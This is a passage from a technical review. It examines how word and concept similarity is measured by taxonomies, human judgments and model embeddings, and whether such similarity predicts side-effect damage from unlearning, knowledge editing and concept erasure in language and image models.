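Researchers usually judge these measures by how closely they match people's average ratings. Resnik used 28 pairs of nouns that students had rated for similarity of meaning. Path length correlated at 0.66 with the ratings, and his own measure at 0.79. When he had ten other people rate the pairs, their individual ratings correlated at 0.90 with the students' averages, which gives a rough upper limit for a program's score. *A Comparison of WordNet and Roget's Taxonomy for Measuring Semantic Similarity* (1998) reports 0.83 for a later measure by Jay Jiang and David Conrath, which combines Resnik's idea with path length.

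This set of pairs is too small to settle which measure is best. The 95% confidence interval for Resnik's correlation of 0.79 runs from about 0.59 to 0.90. A path-length measure he also tried did better than his own on these pairs but worse on a larger set. The pairs also ranged from near-synonyms to unrelated words, so a measure could do well by getting the broad differences right. Testers need to know whether the viola or the double bass is closer to the violin, and WordNet can't help with that even if its overall correlation with human judgments is high.

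How well embeddings predict human judgments depends on what people rated. Static embeddings have not predicted the likeness ratings in SimLex-999 well. Zhang and colleagues found BERT's similarity scores more erratic than those of static embeddings, although BERT did well at predicting the direction of people's associations. BERT dates from 2018, so these findings are weak evidence about newer models.

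SPoSE, the embedding that Zheng and colleagues built from people's odd-one-out choices, does better. Rodriguez and colleagues report that its correlation with human similarity ratings reaches 0.9. The comparison isn't fair, since SPoSE learned from human judgments and the test items were different. Still, the result suggests that SPoSE is a reasonable stand-in for people when it covers the items in question.

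### Birds, bees and penguins

Rodriguez and colleagues also calculated which objects are close to "bird" in SPoSE, while preparing an experiment on how language models extend a property from a category to its members. SPoSE has no entry for birds in general, so they averaged the numbers for all the birds it contains. They published these examples:

| Item | Similarity to "bird" in SPoSE | A bird? |
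|---|---|---|
| eagle | 0.95 | yes |
| bee | 0.92 | no |
| pelican | 0.90 | yes |
| gazelle | 0.87 | no |
| penguin | 0.82 | yes |
| cabinet | 0.08 | no |

A list from a taxonomy such as WordNet would include the penguin and leave out the bee, while a list of everything above 0.85 in SPoSE would do the opposite. The bee's high score makes sense because bees are flying animals, but taxonomies group them with insects regardless of flight.

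SPoSE and the taxonomy are both useful for choosing tests. If an engineer wants a model to forget birds, the taxonomy correctly includes the penguin in the target, and the bee is a neighbour that a tester working from WordNet might not think of. If the target is only the eagle, the penguin and the bee are both possible neighbours, and the tester has a reason to test both.

The gazelle's score is harder to accept, because few people would say that a gazelle is more like a bird than a penguin is. The averaging may be partly responsible, since it keeps what most birds have in common, including what they share with other animals, and loses much of what makes each bird distinctive. As with the musical instruments, the data also include few comparisons this fine, so the order of the eagle, the bee and the pelican is unreliable, though the gap between 0.92 and 0.08 is much more reliable.

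### Should a model supply its own neighbours?

Instead of WordNet or human data, a tester could find neighbours using the internal representations of the model being tested. The obvious objection is that this is circular, because if the model fails to connect two things that people would connect, its list of neighbours will omit that connection.

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a gap in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They learned a mapping from a model's representation of an item, such as Tokyo, to its representation of the category above, such as Japan. On held-out parts of the hierarchy, the mapping found the right category 75% of the time with one Llama model. It correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans, but placed the cetaceans among the fish. A tester who used this mapping to find a mammal's neighbours might therefore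 leave out dolphins.

The circularity is limited, because developers use the embedding only to choose the questions, not to grade the answers. A model that has forgotten how many strings a cello has will fail that question however it was chosen. The problem is more serious when developers use the same embedding to decide which knowledge to protect during training, because a good score would then show only that they had protected what they set out to protect.

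A bigger problem, which also arises when each model is prompted for its own neighbours, is that scores are hard to compare when the lists differ, and the lists can differ a lot. Varma describes work by Laura Wendlandt and colleagues, who measured how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours two embeddings shared. Embeddings tended to share fewer neighbours for rare words, and when they were trained on different kinds of text. A fixed outside measure avoids this problem, whether it comes from WordNet, human judgments or one published embedding. The published embedding would be the least independent of the three, since it probably learned from much the same text as the model being tested.

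A good argument for using the model's own geometry is that an intervention changes the model's weights or activations, so damage should follow how the model stores knowledge, regardless of what people consider similar. If a model represents dolphins as similar to fish, someone who erases its knowledge of fish should also test its knowledge of dolphins, even though dolphins are mammals.

Sakata and colleagues found some support for the idea that this geometry matters. They shifted an item's representation from one category towards another and checked whether the model then considered the new category more likely than the old one. In the Llama model this worked 56% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shifts of the same size in random directions. But in a larger model, Qwen3 14B, the mapping identified the right category for 80% of organisms, while shifting the representation changed the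 model's prediction for only 12%. A model therefore does not always rely on the structure that a tester can read from it. What a tester can read also depends on the method, as two simpler methods found the right category only 55% and 40% of the time on the Llama model.

These experiments moved items between categories on purpose and didn't measure accidental damage, so they don't show that the model's own neighbours are the best ones to test. It seems reasonable to use a fixed list from outside the model when comparing models or methods, and to add a second list from the model's own geometry when looking for damage in one model. The second list should come from the model before the intervention, because the intervention may move the neighbours. The scores from the two lists should stay separate.

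### Cost and coverage

WordNet is free and large. The version Resnik used in 1995 already had about 50,000 noun concepts, compared with 1,854 objects in THINGS. WordNet is best for deciding what belongs to the target and for listing siblings, and anyone can trace why an item is on the list. It has few entries for living people or recent events, so it would be little use for a target such as Britney Spears's conservatorship.

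Modern embedding models can turn any phrase into numbers, so they cover nearly everything, including the Challenger disaster. They are good at suggesting candidates such as the bow and the orchestra, which WordNet's similarity scores would miss. Someone still has to remove hubs, rewordings of the target and items that belong to the target itself.

Human judgments are cheap enough to collect for one important target, such as a dangerous subject that a company wants to erase. At the rate paid for THINGS, half a cent per choice, the 4.70 million published choices cost about $23,500. For a single target, 50 people could each judge 50 candidates for $12.50 at that rate, or $125 at ten times the pay. But at the higher rate, collecting judgments for the 2,000 edits in one of Liu and colleagues' runs would cost $250,000. For work on that scale, testers will need automatic neighbours, and could ask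 people to check a sample of them.

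## Where do human and model similarity differ?

Testers who use a language model's similarity judgments instead of people's will get broadly similar groups of items. The better models predict which of two words most people find closer to a third about as well as another person would. They agree less with people about how typical an item is of its category and about similarity in a particular respect, such as size. They may also group things by type where people would group them by association.

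### How close is the agreement?

*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser et al., 2025) compared 32 open language models with people on a triplet task. The human judgments came from an existing dataset in which 1,322 people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, the reference word. Excluding ties, there were 2,539 triplets, each with at least 17 judgments. For each layer of each model, the model's choice was the word whose embedding had the higher cosine similarity to the reference word. The paper counted how often the model's choice matched that of most people.

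The average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time, and random choice would give 50%. At their best layers, the 15 models with extra training to follow instructions (instruction tuning) scored between 77% and 82%. Some models without this training did much worse, at around 60% to 67%, but another scored 82% with only 450 million parameters. Size made no consistent difference. The scores are slightly inflated, because Linhardt and colleagues picked each model's best layer using the same triplets that produced the scores.

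A model that scores 82% is about as useful as one more volunteer, and it still disagrees with most people on about 460 of the 2,539 triplets. Averaging over 50 people cancels out most of their individual quirks, but repeating the model's comparison doesn't remove its errors, because the same embeddings give the same errors every time.

A model's distances also say little about how divided people are. For each triplet, Linhardt and colleagues measured how clearly the model preferred one word by

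$$\text{clarity}=1-\frac{d_{\text{near}}}{d_{\text{far}}},$$

where $d_{\text{near}}$ and $d_{\text{far}}$ are the distances from the reference word to the nearer and the farther option. Clarity is 0 when the two options are equally close. Its correlation with how strongly people agreed was below 0.4 in every model, whatever the model's size. With as few as 17 votes per triplet, the human figures are noisy too, which probably explains part of the weak result. Still, a tester who wants to know whether people would find the viola much closer to the violin than the cello, or only slightly closer, can't read this from a model's distances.

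Xu and colleagues found that the method of getting an embedding from a model greatly affects how well it matches human similarity judgments. They gave Llama 3 70B a description of each object instead of its name, along with examples of other descriptions and the words they define. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat". The resulting similarities correlated at 0.78 with the human ratings in SimLex-999, compared with 0.46 for FastText, a static embedding. They also predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices in THINGS, compared with 43.5% for FastText. Llama's score is a little over half of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling, while SPoSE's is about nine tenths of the way. Part of the remaining gap may arise because people saw photographs and the model received only text.

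The largest comparison, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), covers 77 open models. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, using 128 objects from THINGS. The researchers built a map of the objects from each model's answers, then rotated, shifted and rescaled it to fit the map from human judgments as closely as possible. Instruction tuning was the best predictor of a good fit. Larger models also fitted better on average, but size added little to the prediction after accounting for other features of the models.

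The fit was better for furniture and containers than for animals and food. It was also better for typical objects, and worse for words with several meanings. A tester should therefore be more cautious about using a model's judgments when the target is an animal than when it is furniture. FastText fitted the human map notably well despite being far smaller than the language models, which is hard to reconcile with the result of Xu and colleagues. But the two studies scored agreement differently, and a method that reproduces the overall layout of a map may still predict single choices poorly.

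### Do models prefer likeness to association?

When asked whether "rat" or "meow" was closer in meaning to "cat", most people chose "meow". All 17 models without instruction tuning chose "rat". Most people also matched "dryer" with "lint" and "surfboard" with "pier", while the models matched them with "dishwasher" and "toothbrush". Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes match words by association where models match them by type.

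They warn against drawing strong conclusions from these examples. They selected cases where people largely agreed and all the models disagreed with them, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is. Other embeddings show the opposite tendency. In one, "headlight" was closer to "vehicle" than "sled" was. The human answers also depend on the instructions. The volunteers had to say which word was closer in meaning, but unlike the SimLex-999 raters, they weren't told whether an association should count.

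If the pattern is common, a model's list of neighbours for the violin would include many instruments but might leave out the bow, the orchestra and the city of Cremona. A tester could make up for this by separately asking the model for things that people associate with violins.

A model's associations are also less varied than people's. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared three models with people on 490 cue words. The models' responses varied less than those of 100 people, even at settings that made them more random. Those settings also tended to make the responses less typical of what people say. For some cues, the models' responses matched the human ones poorly. A tester who asks one model for associations a hundred times may therefore miss neighbours that only a few people would think of. Those neighbours could be useful because a developer is unlikely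 to have protected them.

### Relations and sentences

A test of a knowledge edit uses facts as well as single words, so it also matters whether models and people treat the same relations as similar. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), people and models completed 846 analogies, such as (to invent an example) "violin is to bow as drum is to...". The study placed the answers in a word embedding and compared the average position of the human answers with the average position of each model's answers. Two random halves of the human answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.898. The closest models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, reached 0.825 and 0.824 with the human answers, so their answers were broadly similar to people's but still distinguishable from them.

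In older models, the difference was larger for sentences. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) tested BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. "The violinist praised the cellist" and "the cellist praised the violinist" have the same grammar but opposite meanings. People judged pairs like this no more similar than pairs that differed in both grammar and meaning. The similarity of the models' embeddings depended more on grammar than on who did what to whom.

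A tester who used these embeddings to find facts close to an edited one would probably get too many questions with the same form. These are useful as syntactic neighbours, but the tester might mistake them for neighbours in meaning. The search could also miss rewordings of the edited fact, such as "the cellist was the one the violinist praised".

Human and model similarity also differ for figurative language. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that, of the models it tested, GPT-4 matched people most closely. But for sarcasm and recent slang, the models agreed with people less than people agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.75 in the second of its two experiments. This would matter most to someone who steers a model's tone and wants to know which other tones might change.

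### Why do models do so badly on typicality?

Shani and colleagues tested more than 40 models on the 1970s typicality data they had digitised. They first checked whether the models' embeddings contained the human categories. They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the items into as many groups as there were human categories, and scored the match from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The average score was about 0.45 for the embeddings that enter a model's first layer, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT scored 0.60, although some of the other models were more than a hundred times larger.

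For most models, the rank correlation between the human ratings and the cosine similarity of each item to its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", was below 0.2. It was higher, at roughly 0.25 to 0.40, for the static embeddings Word2vec and GloVe and for some models built to represent text rather than generate it.

A correlation of 0.2 means that a model puts two random members of a category in the same order as people about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT's correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 63%.

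These results show that the method fails, but they are weaker evidence that the models lack the knowledge. Shani and colleagues mainly used the input embeddings, before the model has done any processing, and didn't ask the models which birds were typical. They also tried the layer that best recovered the categories and found even weaker correlations, but another layer might have been better for typicality. Linhardt and colleagues, by contrast, reported results from the layer that did best on the task itself.

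The cosine between an item and its category's name is also a doubtful measure of typicality. The guitar is a very typical musical instrument, but people say that someone "plays the guitar" and seldom that someone "plays the musical instrument", so the two terms occur in different sentences. An item's average similarity to the other members of its category would be a closer measure, since typical items share many features with the rest of their category.

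In a revised version of the paper, Shani and colleagues say their measures are a proxy that doesn't capture every aspect of how people form concepts. They also report that the number of tokens in a word didn't explain the results, and that the models did no better on typicality with items translated into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian.

Their broader conclusion, that models sacrifice nuance for statistical efficiency, has a further problem. They found that the models' groups were more compact than human categories, but they formed those groups with k-means, which makes groups as compact as it can, and they measured compactness in the models' own embeddings. Human categories were therefore likely to score as less compact, regardless of what the models had learned.

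Sorting instruments by their cosine with "musical instrument" is a poor way for a tester to choose ten that range from typical to atypical. The order would be close to random, so the chime could easily rank above the guitar, and the tester might think the set covered the whole category when it didn't. Where there are no human norms, asking the model directly might work better, but the tester would need to check a few of its answers against people's.

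### Size, kind and context

People can compare objects by size alone, ignoring what kind of thing they are. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do the same. They used 46 roughly round objects, of which 25 were manufactured and 21 were fruits or vegetables, with similar size ranges for the two groups. People and models judged which of two objects was more similar to a third, either in size or in kind. The models were Qwen 2.5 and two sizes of Gemma 2.

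Studdiford and colleagues built a flat map of the objects from each set of 2,500 model judgments and correlated it with the human maps for size and kind. The table shows the results for a neutral question, which mentioned neither size nor kind, and for questions that named one of them.

| Model | Kind, neutral question | Kind, asked about kind | Size, neutral question | Size, asked about size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
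| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

With the neutral question, all three models were closer to the human map for kind. Asking about size helped only the largest model. For Qwen, the correlation fell to 0.34, which isn't significantly different from zero.

Some of the methods nevertheless answered individual questions about as accurately as people, which is possible because many of the comparisons are easy. A model can correctly judge that an orange is closer in size to a baseball than to a yoga ball and still arrange the 46 objects differently from people. Accuracy on easy questions therefore does not show that a model will find the right neighbours, which requires closer comparisons.

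Studdiford and colleagues also tried several ways of steering the models by changing their activations, including one much like Ong and colleagues' method. None was as accurate as naming the respect in the question. On kind, the correlations with the human map ranged from 0.26 to 0.66. On size, only one method, tested on one model, had a correlation clearly above zero (0.56).

If a tester asks a model like these for objects similar in size to a violin, it might suggest a cello, which is also a string instrument but much too big. The error would be harder to notice with less familiar targets, because a list of things of the same kind looks sensible. A tester who asked for events with causes similar to those of the Challenger disaster might get other space accidents, regardless of their causes.

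The other items on display can also provide context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed embeddings picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. But when people also see a deer, they pick the canoe, because the other pictures contain animals.

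Born and colleagues let the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ depend on a context image $c$:

$$s_c(i,j)=x_i^{\top}A_c\,x_j.$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the images' embeddings, and $A_c$ is a matrix that a small network calculates from the context image. If $A_c$ leaves the embeddings unchanged, the formula gives ordinary cosine similarity. Otherwise, it stretches the space in some directions, as Nosofsky's attention weights do. Using the context improved accuracy by up to 15% over a version that ignored it. Accuracy also rose for models that had already been trained to match human similarity judgments.

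The human task makes the improvement look more general than it is. People saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues then grouped those two with an unchosen picture, which they treated as the odd one out. The central picture was both the context and the standard of comparison, so any method that ignored it left out half of the question. Still, a tester who wants neighbours in a stated respect would probably do better with embeddings that take that respect into account.

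### Does the answer depend on the task?

Human judgments looked far more consistent across tasks than those of language models in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians to compare features listed by Dutch speakers in Belgium with triplet choices and pair ratings by Americans. They made a map of the items from each task and measured how much of the variation in distances was shared between maps. The feature and triplet maps shared 96% of this variation, the feature and rating maps 84%, and the triplet and rating maps 72%.

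GPT-3 matched people well on some tasks. Its feature map accounted for 89% of the variation in the human feature map, and its triplet map for 80% of the variation in the human triplet map, but its pair ratings accounted for only 51% of the variation in human pair ratings. GPT-3 was also inconsistent across tasks, since its pair ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in either of its other two maps. For some models, asking for step-by-step reasoning brought the answers closer to people's, but none became as consistent across tasks as people were.

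The human figures are less impressive than they look, because two maps can share most of their variation just by putting hammers far from crocodiles, even if they differ on which animal is closest to a crocodile. That finer order matters more for choosing neighbours. All three human maps clearly separated the tools from the animals, but most of the finer groupings showed up only in the feature map.

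Newer models seem to be more consistent, at least in some ways. Xu and colleagues checked whether Llama 3 70B organised objects the same way when the examples in its prompt changed. The similarities it produced after one example correlated at 0.80 with those it produced after 120 examples. After 24 examples, the correlation was 0.97. This is good evidence that the structure is stable across prompts, but it doesn't show that the model would give the same answers in a different task.

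Linhardt and colleagues found that small models' embeddings matched human similarity judgments better than their answers did. Embeddings from the best layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with the human majority on 80% of triplets, but when the model was asked in words, its answers agreed on only 48%, no better than guessing. The three-billion version scored 69% when asked, and the eight-billion version scored 82%, the same as its embeddings. Testers should therefore use embeddings for small models, but either method may work for larger ones.

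Huynh found that models can respond consistently to the items in a word game and still score no better than random choice, so consistent answers aren't necessarily good ones. If a tester asks a model to rate pairs and then to pick the odd one out, and gets two different lists of neighbours, the disagreement is a useful warning. But even if the lists agree, both could differ from what people would say.

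### Vision models

Making vision models larger hasn't reliably brought their similarity judgments closer to people's. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared vision models with people's odd-one-out choices in the THINGS dataset and found that the training data and training goal affected the match much more than the model's size or design.

Training a language model on pictures as well as text doesn't seem to help either. Among the 77 models that Studdiford and colleagues compared, those trained on images fitted the human map no better than the others, and slightly worse once the researchers controlled for other features. The sample included few such models, so this result could easily change.

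Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for the source of the differences. For each of 162 vision models, they described the similarities between 22,248 photographs with 50 dimensions, then measured how often each dimension reappeared in other models. For each model, the more widely shared half of the dimensions predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the other half. The average accuracies were 42% and 37%, where guessing would give 33%.

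People could usually see what the most widely shared dimensions meant, such as "animals" or "food", but they found no clear meaning in 78% of the least shared ones. Yet the least shared dimensions contributed just as much to a model's own similarity scores. Neighbours chosen from human data alone can therefore miss pictures that a model treats as similar for reasons no volunteer would think of. If erasing "red car" also damaged pictures linked to it only through such a dimension, a list of things people find similar to red cars wouldn't include them. The models studied recognise or describe pictures, so image generators may be different.

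Training models on human similarity judgments can reduce the difference. Mahner and colleagues examined nine models that other researchers had trained further in this way. In eight of them, the dimensions became more like those of other models, and agreement with human choices rose. Such a model would be a better substitute for people but a worse guide to similarity in the original model.

### Which models have researchers tested?

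Most of these comparisons used open models, because researchers need access to a model's internal numbers to study its embeddings.

| Study | Open language models | Closed language models |
|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | FLAN models | GPT-3 |
| Linhardt and colleagues | 32, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 | none |
| Shani and colleagues | over 40, with up to 72 billion parameters | none |
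| Studdiford and colleagues, size and kind | Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 | none |
| Studdiford and colleagues, 77 models | 77, with up to 42 billion parameters | GPT-5.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | 67, mainly Llama 3 70B | none |

GPT-5.4 is the most capable model in the table. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may not share the failures on size and typicality. Triplet questions don't require access to a model's internals, so researchers could easily run the same tests on current closed models.

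A more capable model does not always judge similarity more like people do. Among the open models, those with higher scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, tended to fit the human map better (a correlation of 0.74). But GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on those tasks and fitted the map less well than some open models with much lower scores. A tester who wants to use a new model in place of volunteers should first compare its answers with people's on a sample of items close to the target.

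## Does similarity predict where an intervention does damage?

Most studies find that an intervention does more damage close to its target than far away. They measure closeness either with an embedding from another model or inside the changed model. No published study appears to have tested whether human similarity judgments predict damage. They may not always do so, because some damage spreads between items that people wouldn't find alike, such as identically worded questions about two unrelated people.

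### Damage near and far

Su used Wikipedia passages to test how far damage spreads. An embedding model sorted the passages into ten topics, and Su drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. Su then applied three unlearning methods to two language models, with a separate run for each of the 100 sets.

Su measured the damage by *perplexity*, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text. For a passage of $n$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$th token,

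$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big).$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

Gradient ascent, the crudest of the three methods, reverses ordinary training to make the passages to be forgotten (the forget set) less probable. On Llama 3.1 8B, it multiplied average perplexity by 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on other passages about the same topic, and 2.42 on other topics. The order was the same for both models and all three methods, but the size of the increases varied widely. NPO and UNDIAL (which trains the model on an adjusted version of its own outputs) multiplied perplexity on the forget set by at most 1.65.

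These figures support testing close to the target, but they also show that distant topics can suffer. Su compares the damage to a test set with the damage to the forget set by the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\log(\text{test perplexity after}/\text{before})}{\log(\text{forget perplexity after}/\text{before})}.$$

The ratio is 0 if the test passages are unaffected and 1 if they are harmed as much as the forgotten ones. For gradient ascent on Llama, the averages give a ratio of about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for the other topics. Gradient ascent does nothing to protect other knowledge, so methods that also train on a retain set should protect it better.

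The gap between near and distant topics was smaller when Su measured accuracy instead of perplexity. In a multiple-choice test of the Llama model after gradient ascent, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. The 0.7-point difference between the same topic and other topics is only slight evidence that staying within the topic would help a tester find wrong answers.

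### Predicting the damage in advance

Su also tried to predict $\rho$ before any unlearning, using 80 measurements of the forget set and the test set. These included passage length, variety of vocabulary and the distance between the two sets' average embeddings. Su trained a predictor on eight topics and tested it on a ninth, repeating this until each of the nine had been the test topic. Distance had the largest effect of any measurement, and unlearning did less damage on test sets farther from the forget set. Length and vocabulary also mattered.

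It's unclear how accurate the predictions were. In the text, Su reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between predicted and actual damage for gradient ascent, but a table in the paper gives 0.54 for Llama under what Su describes as the same procedure. Su doesn't explain the difference. The predictions also accounted for up to 82% of the variation in damage in that setting, which implies an ordinary correlation of at least 0.90 and fits the higher figure better. The lower figure might come from ranking test sets within one topic at a time, where the sets differ less, but that is a guess.

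The table is still useful for comparing predictors. When the predictor used only the positions of the two average embeddings, the rank correlation was 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. When it used all 80 measurements, the correlations were 0.54, 0.56 and 0.59. Closeness in meaning was therefore only part of what made passages vulnerable to gradient ascent and NPO. For UNDIAL, the other measurements did not improve the prediction.

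All of these results are about sets of passages, so a tester can't use them to predict whether unlearning violins will do more damage to a model's knowledge of violas or of cellos.

### Why damage spreads

Suppose a model gives the right answer to question $x$ with probability $P(x)$. The gradient $\nabla P(x)$ is a list of numbers showing how this probability would respond to a small increase in each of the model's weights. To make the model forget $x$, a simple method moves the weights a small step $\eta$ in the opposite direction. The probability of the right answer to another question, $y$, then changes by roughly

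$$\Delta P(y)\approx-\eta\,\nabla P(x)\cdot\nabla P(y).$$

The dot means we multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add the results. If both answers depend on the same weights in the same way, the sum is large and the model forgets both. If they depend on different weights, the sum is near zero and the model keeps its answer to $y$. The formula doesn't include what the questions mean. Meaning matters only because training usually, though not always, stores related knowledge in the same weights.

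*Forgetting Has Neighbors* works this out for linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each of an item's features by a weight and adding up. Gradient ascent on one deleted item, with features $x_f$, moves the weights only in the direction of $x_f$. The prediction for another item, $x_q$, therefore changes in proportion to $x_q\cdot x_f$. Compared with a model retrained without the deleted item, the expected squared error rises by approximately

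$$c\,(x_q\cdot x_f)^2,$$

where $c$ is the same for every $x_q$. For example, suppose that the violin is (1.5, 1), the cello (1.5, 0) and the hammer (0, 1), as before. If we delete the violin, the products are 2.25 for the cello and 1 for the hammer, so the error rises about five times as much for the cello.

Because the formula squares the product, the deletion damages an item that points in the opposite direction from the deleted one as much as an item that points in the same direction. A tester who ranked candidates by cosine similarity would put the opposite item last. Ranking them by the absolute value of the cosine would be better, at least in this simple setting.

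When a model is made to forget several items, the damage can reach others that aren't especially close to any of them. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* also analyses a method that trains the model on random labels for the forgotten items. Under this method, another item is at risk to the extent that its features are a combination of the forgotten items' features. Suppose a model represented 25 forgotten facts by 25 directions at right angles to one another. A fact represented by an equal mixture of all 25 would have a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to each, yet it could be fully exposed to the damage. Someone who looked up the nearest neighbours of each forgotten fact separately would probably miss it.

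In the same analysis, further training on the retain set could make the model match a retrained one on every retained item and still leave errors on other nearby items. This is another reason to test with questions the model hasn't seen in training.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* tested image classifiers. When a model unlearned the handwritten digit 9, for instance, its accuracy fell most on the digits it represented as closest to 9. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in language models, whose performance degraded more on retained items that they represented as closer to the items being unlearned. The researchers used this pattern to decide which items the model should practise most during unlearning.

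Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) argue more generally in *GONE* that if a change to the weights moves the model's representation of one input, it must also move the representations of all inputs close enough to it. This explains why nearby inputs are at risk, although a representation can move without changing the answer. It doesn't show that distant inputs are safe, because the argument sets no limit on how far their representations can move.

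Their benchmark takes its facts from knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. The model should forget one fact but retain others about the same subject whose answers are more than three links away from the forgotten answer. If the forgotten fact is Einstein's Nobel Prize, for example, his birthplace might be one to retain. On questions about the facts to retain, a Llama 3 model scored 0.73 before any change. It scored 0.51 after editing with AlphaEdit and 0.59 after editing with WISE, but 0.94 after NPO. A change can therefore damage facts whose answers are far from the forgotten one in the graph, and the choice of method can matter more than the distance.

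### Cups, wine glasses and oboes

Studies of image generators have measured damage to individual concepts, which makes it easier to see what the damaged concepts have in common. Saha and colleagues used four methods to erase "cup" from the generator Stable Diffusion. Before erasure, a classifier recognised a cup in 92% of the relevant images. Afterwards, it did so in only 8% to 10%. Recognition of "wine glass", which they had not targeted, also fell, from 91% to between 41% and 47%.

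Across all the targets, erasing a concept did more damage to concepts closer to it in CLIP, an embedding that covers both text and pictures. But some of the damage was hard to foresee. The generator could no longer draw a green handbag after "green broccoli" was erased, though the two share only a colour. Erasing "large bed" gave it trouble with a red clock, which shares neither the object nor the attribute.

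Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, erased concepts one at a time and measured the effect on a fixed set of 25 concepts, five each of dogs, vehicles, wind instruments, buildings and pieces of equipment. They generated 500 images of each concept and counted how many a classifier recognised. Erasing the English springer spaniel clearly harmed images of the other dogs but left most of the remaining concepts almost unchanged.

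Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. An ordinary distance can't predict this difference because it is the same in both directions. Tversky's contrast model could represent it, but nobody seems to have checked whether asymmetries in human similarity judgments go in the same direction as those in the damage.

The oboe and the bell cote, a small structure that holds church bells, didn't fit the pattern. The generator got worse at producing them whichever concept the researchers erased, including Van Gogh and Taylor Swift. Before any erasure, it produced recognisable versions of these two only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others. In a later version of Stable Diffusion, the vulnerable concepts were the bell cote and the projector.

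A likely explanation is that even a small change can make a model fail at something it barely manages. Testers should therefore include some items that the model was already unreliable on, even if they have nothing to do with the target. Finding these items requires testing the original model, because a similarity measure won't identify them.

Bui and colleagues also showed that the damage depends on what replaces the erased concept. Many methods teach the generator to treat the unwanted concept as an empty prompt. Substituting a close relative, such as the Clumber spaniel for the English springer, preserved other concepts better. Substituting a synonym did even less damage but didn't remove the target properly. The neighbours were the same each time, so no measure of their similarity to the target could have predicted these differences.

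*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways two concepts can be close. The table shows how much three erasure methods reduced accuracy, in percentage points, on concepts they were meant to leave intact.

| Relation to the erased concept | Example | MACE | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looks similar | cat and tiger | 18.6 | 20.7 | 19.6 |
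| artist with a similar style | Van Gogh and Cézanne | 19.8 | 41.6 | 46.2 |
| related kind in a hierarchy | goldfish and koi | 25.2 | 32.0 | 55.4 |
| familiar pair | sun and moon | 17.8 | 23.9 | 31.0 |

Erasing a concept damaged the concepts it is commonly paired with about as much as its look-alikes, or more. This is a reason to test "bow" as well as "cello" after erasing "violin". The comparison is rough because each row averages over only 8 to 15 erased concepts, and the rows use different ones. Another method, UCE, lowered scores on look-alikes by only 2.3 points, but the erased objects were still recognisable 42% of the time.

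Before they began, Amara and colleagues removed concepts that the generator consistently drew badly. That makes their scores easier to interpret, but it also means they were unlikely to find another case like the oboe.

### Facts that move together without being alike

In language models, researchers have measured closeness more directly. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compared the gradients of two facts by their cosine similarity, which they call GradSim:

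$$\text{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla P(x),\,\nabla P(y)\big).$$

Researchers edited one fact in a model and checked whether its answers about related facts changed as they should. For example, if an edit makes the model say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, the model should also say that he speaks Arabic.

Across 12 results, GradSim's correlation with the success of these changes ranged from 0.01 to 0.85. Most of the low correlations are probably due to a score that divides by the change in the edited fact, which gives extreme values when that change is small. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme values, ranged from 0.45 to 0.81. This is fairly good evidence that facts with similar gradients change together. It is only indirect evidence about side effects, because Qin and colleagues measured changes they wanted.

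An edit can also spread wrongly between statements with high GradSim. GradSim was high between a fact and its negation, and after the edit the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Qin and colleagues' abstract associates such failures with low GradSim, but their results for negation show the opposite. A tester who collected facts with similar meanings might not think to include negations.

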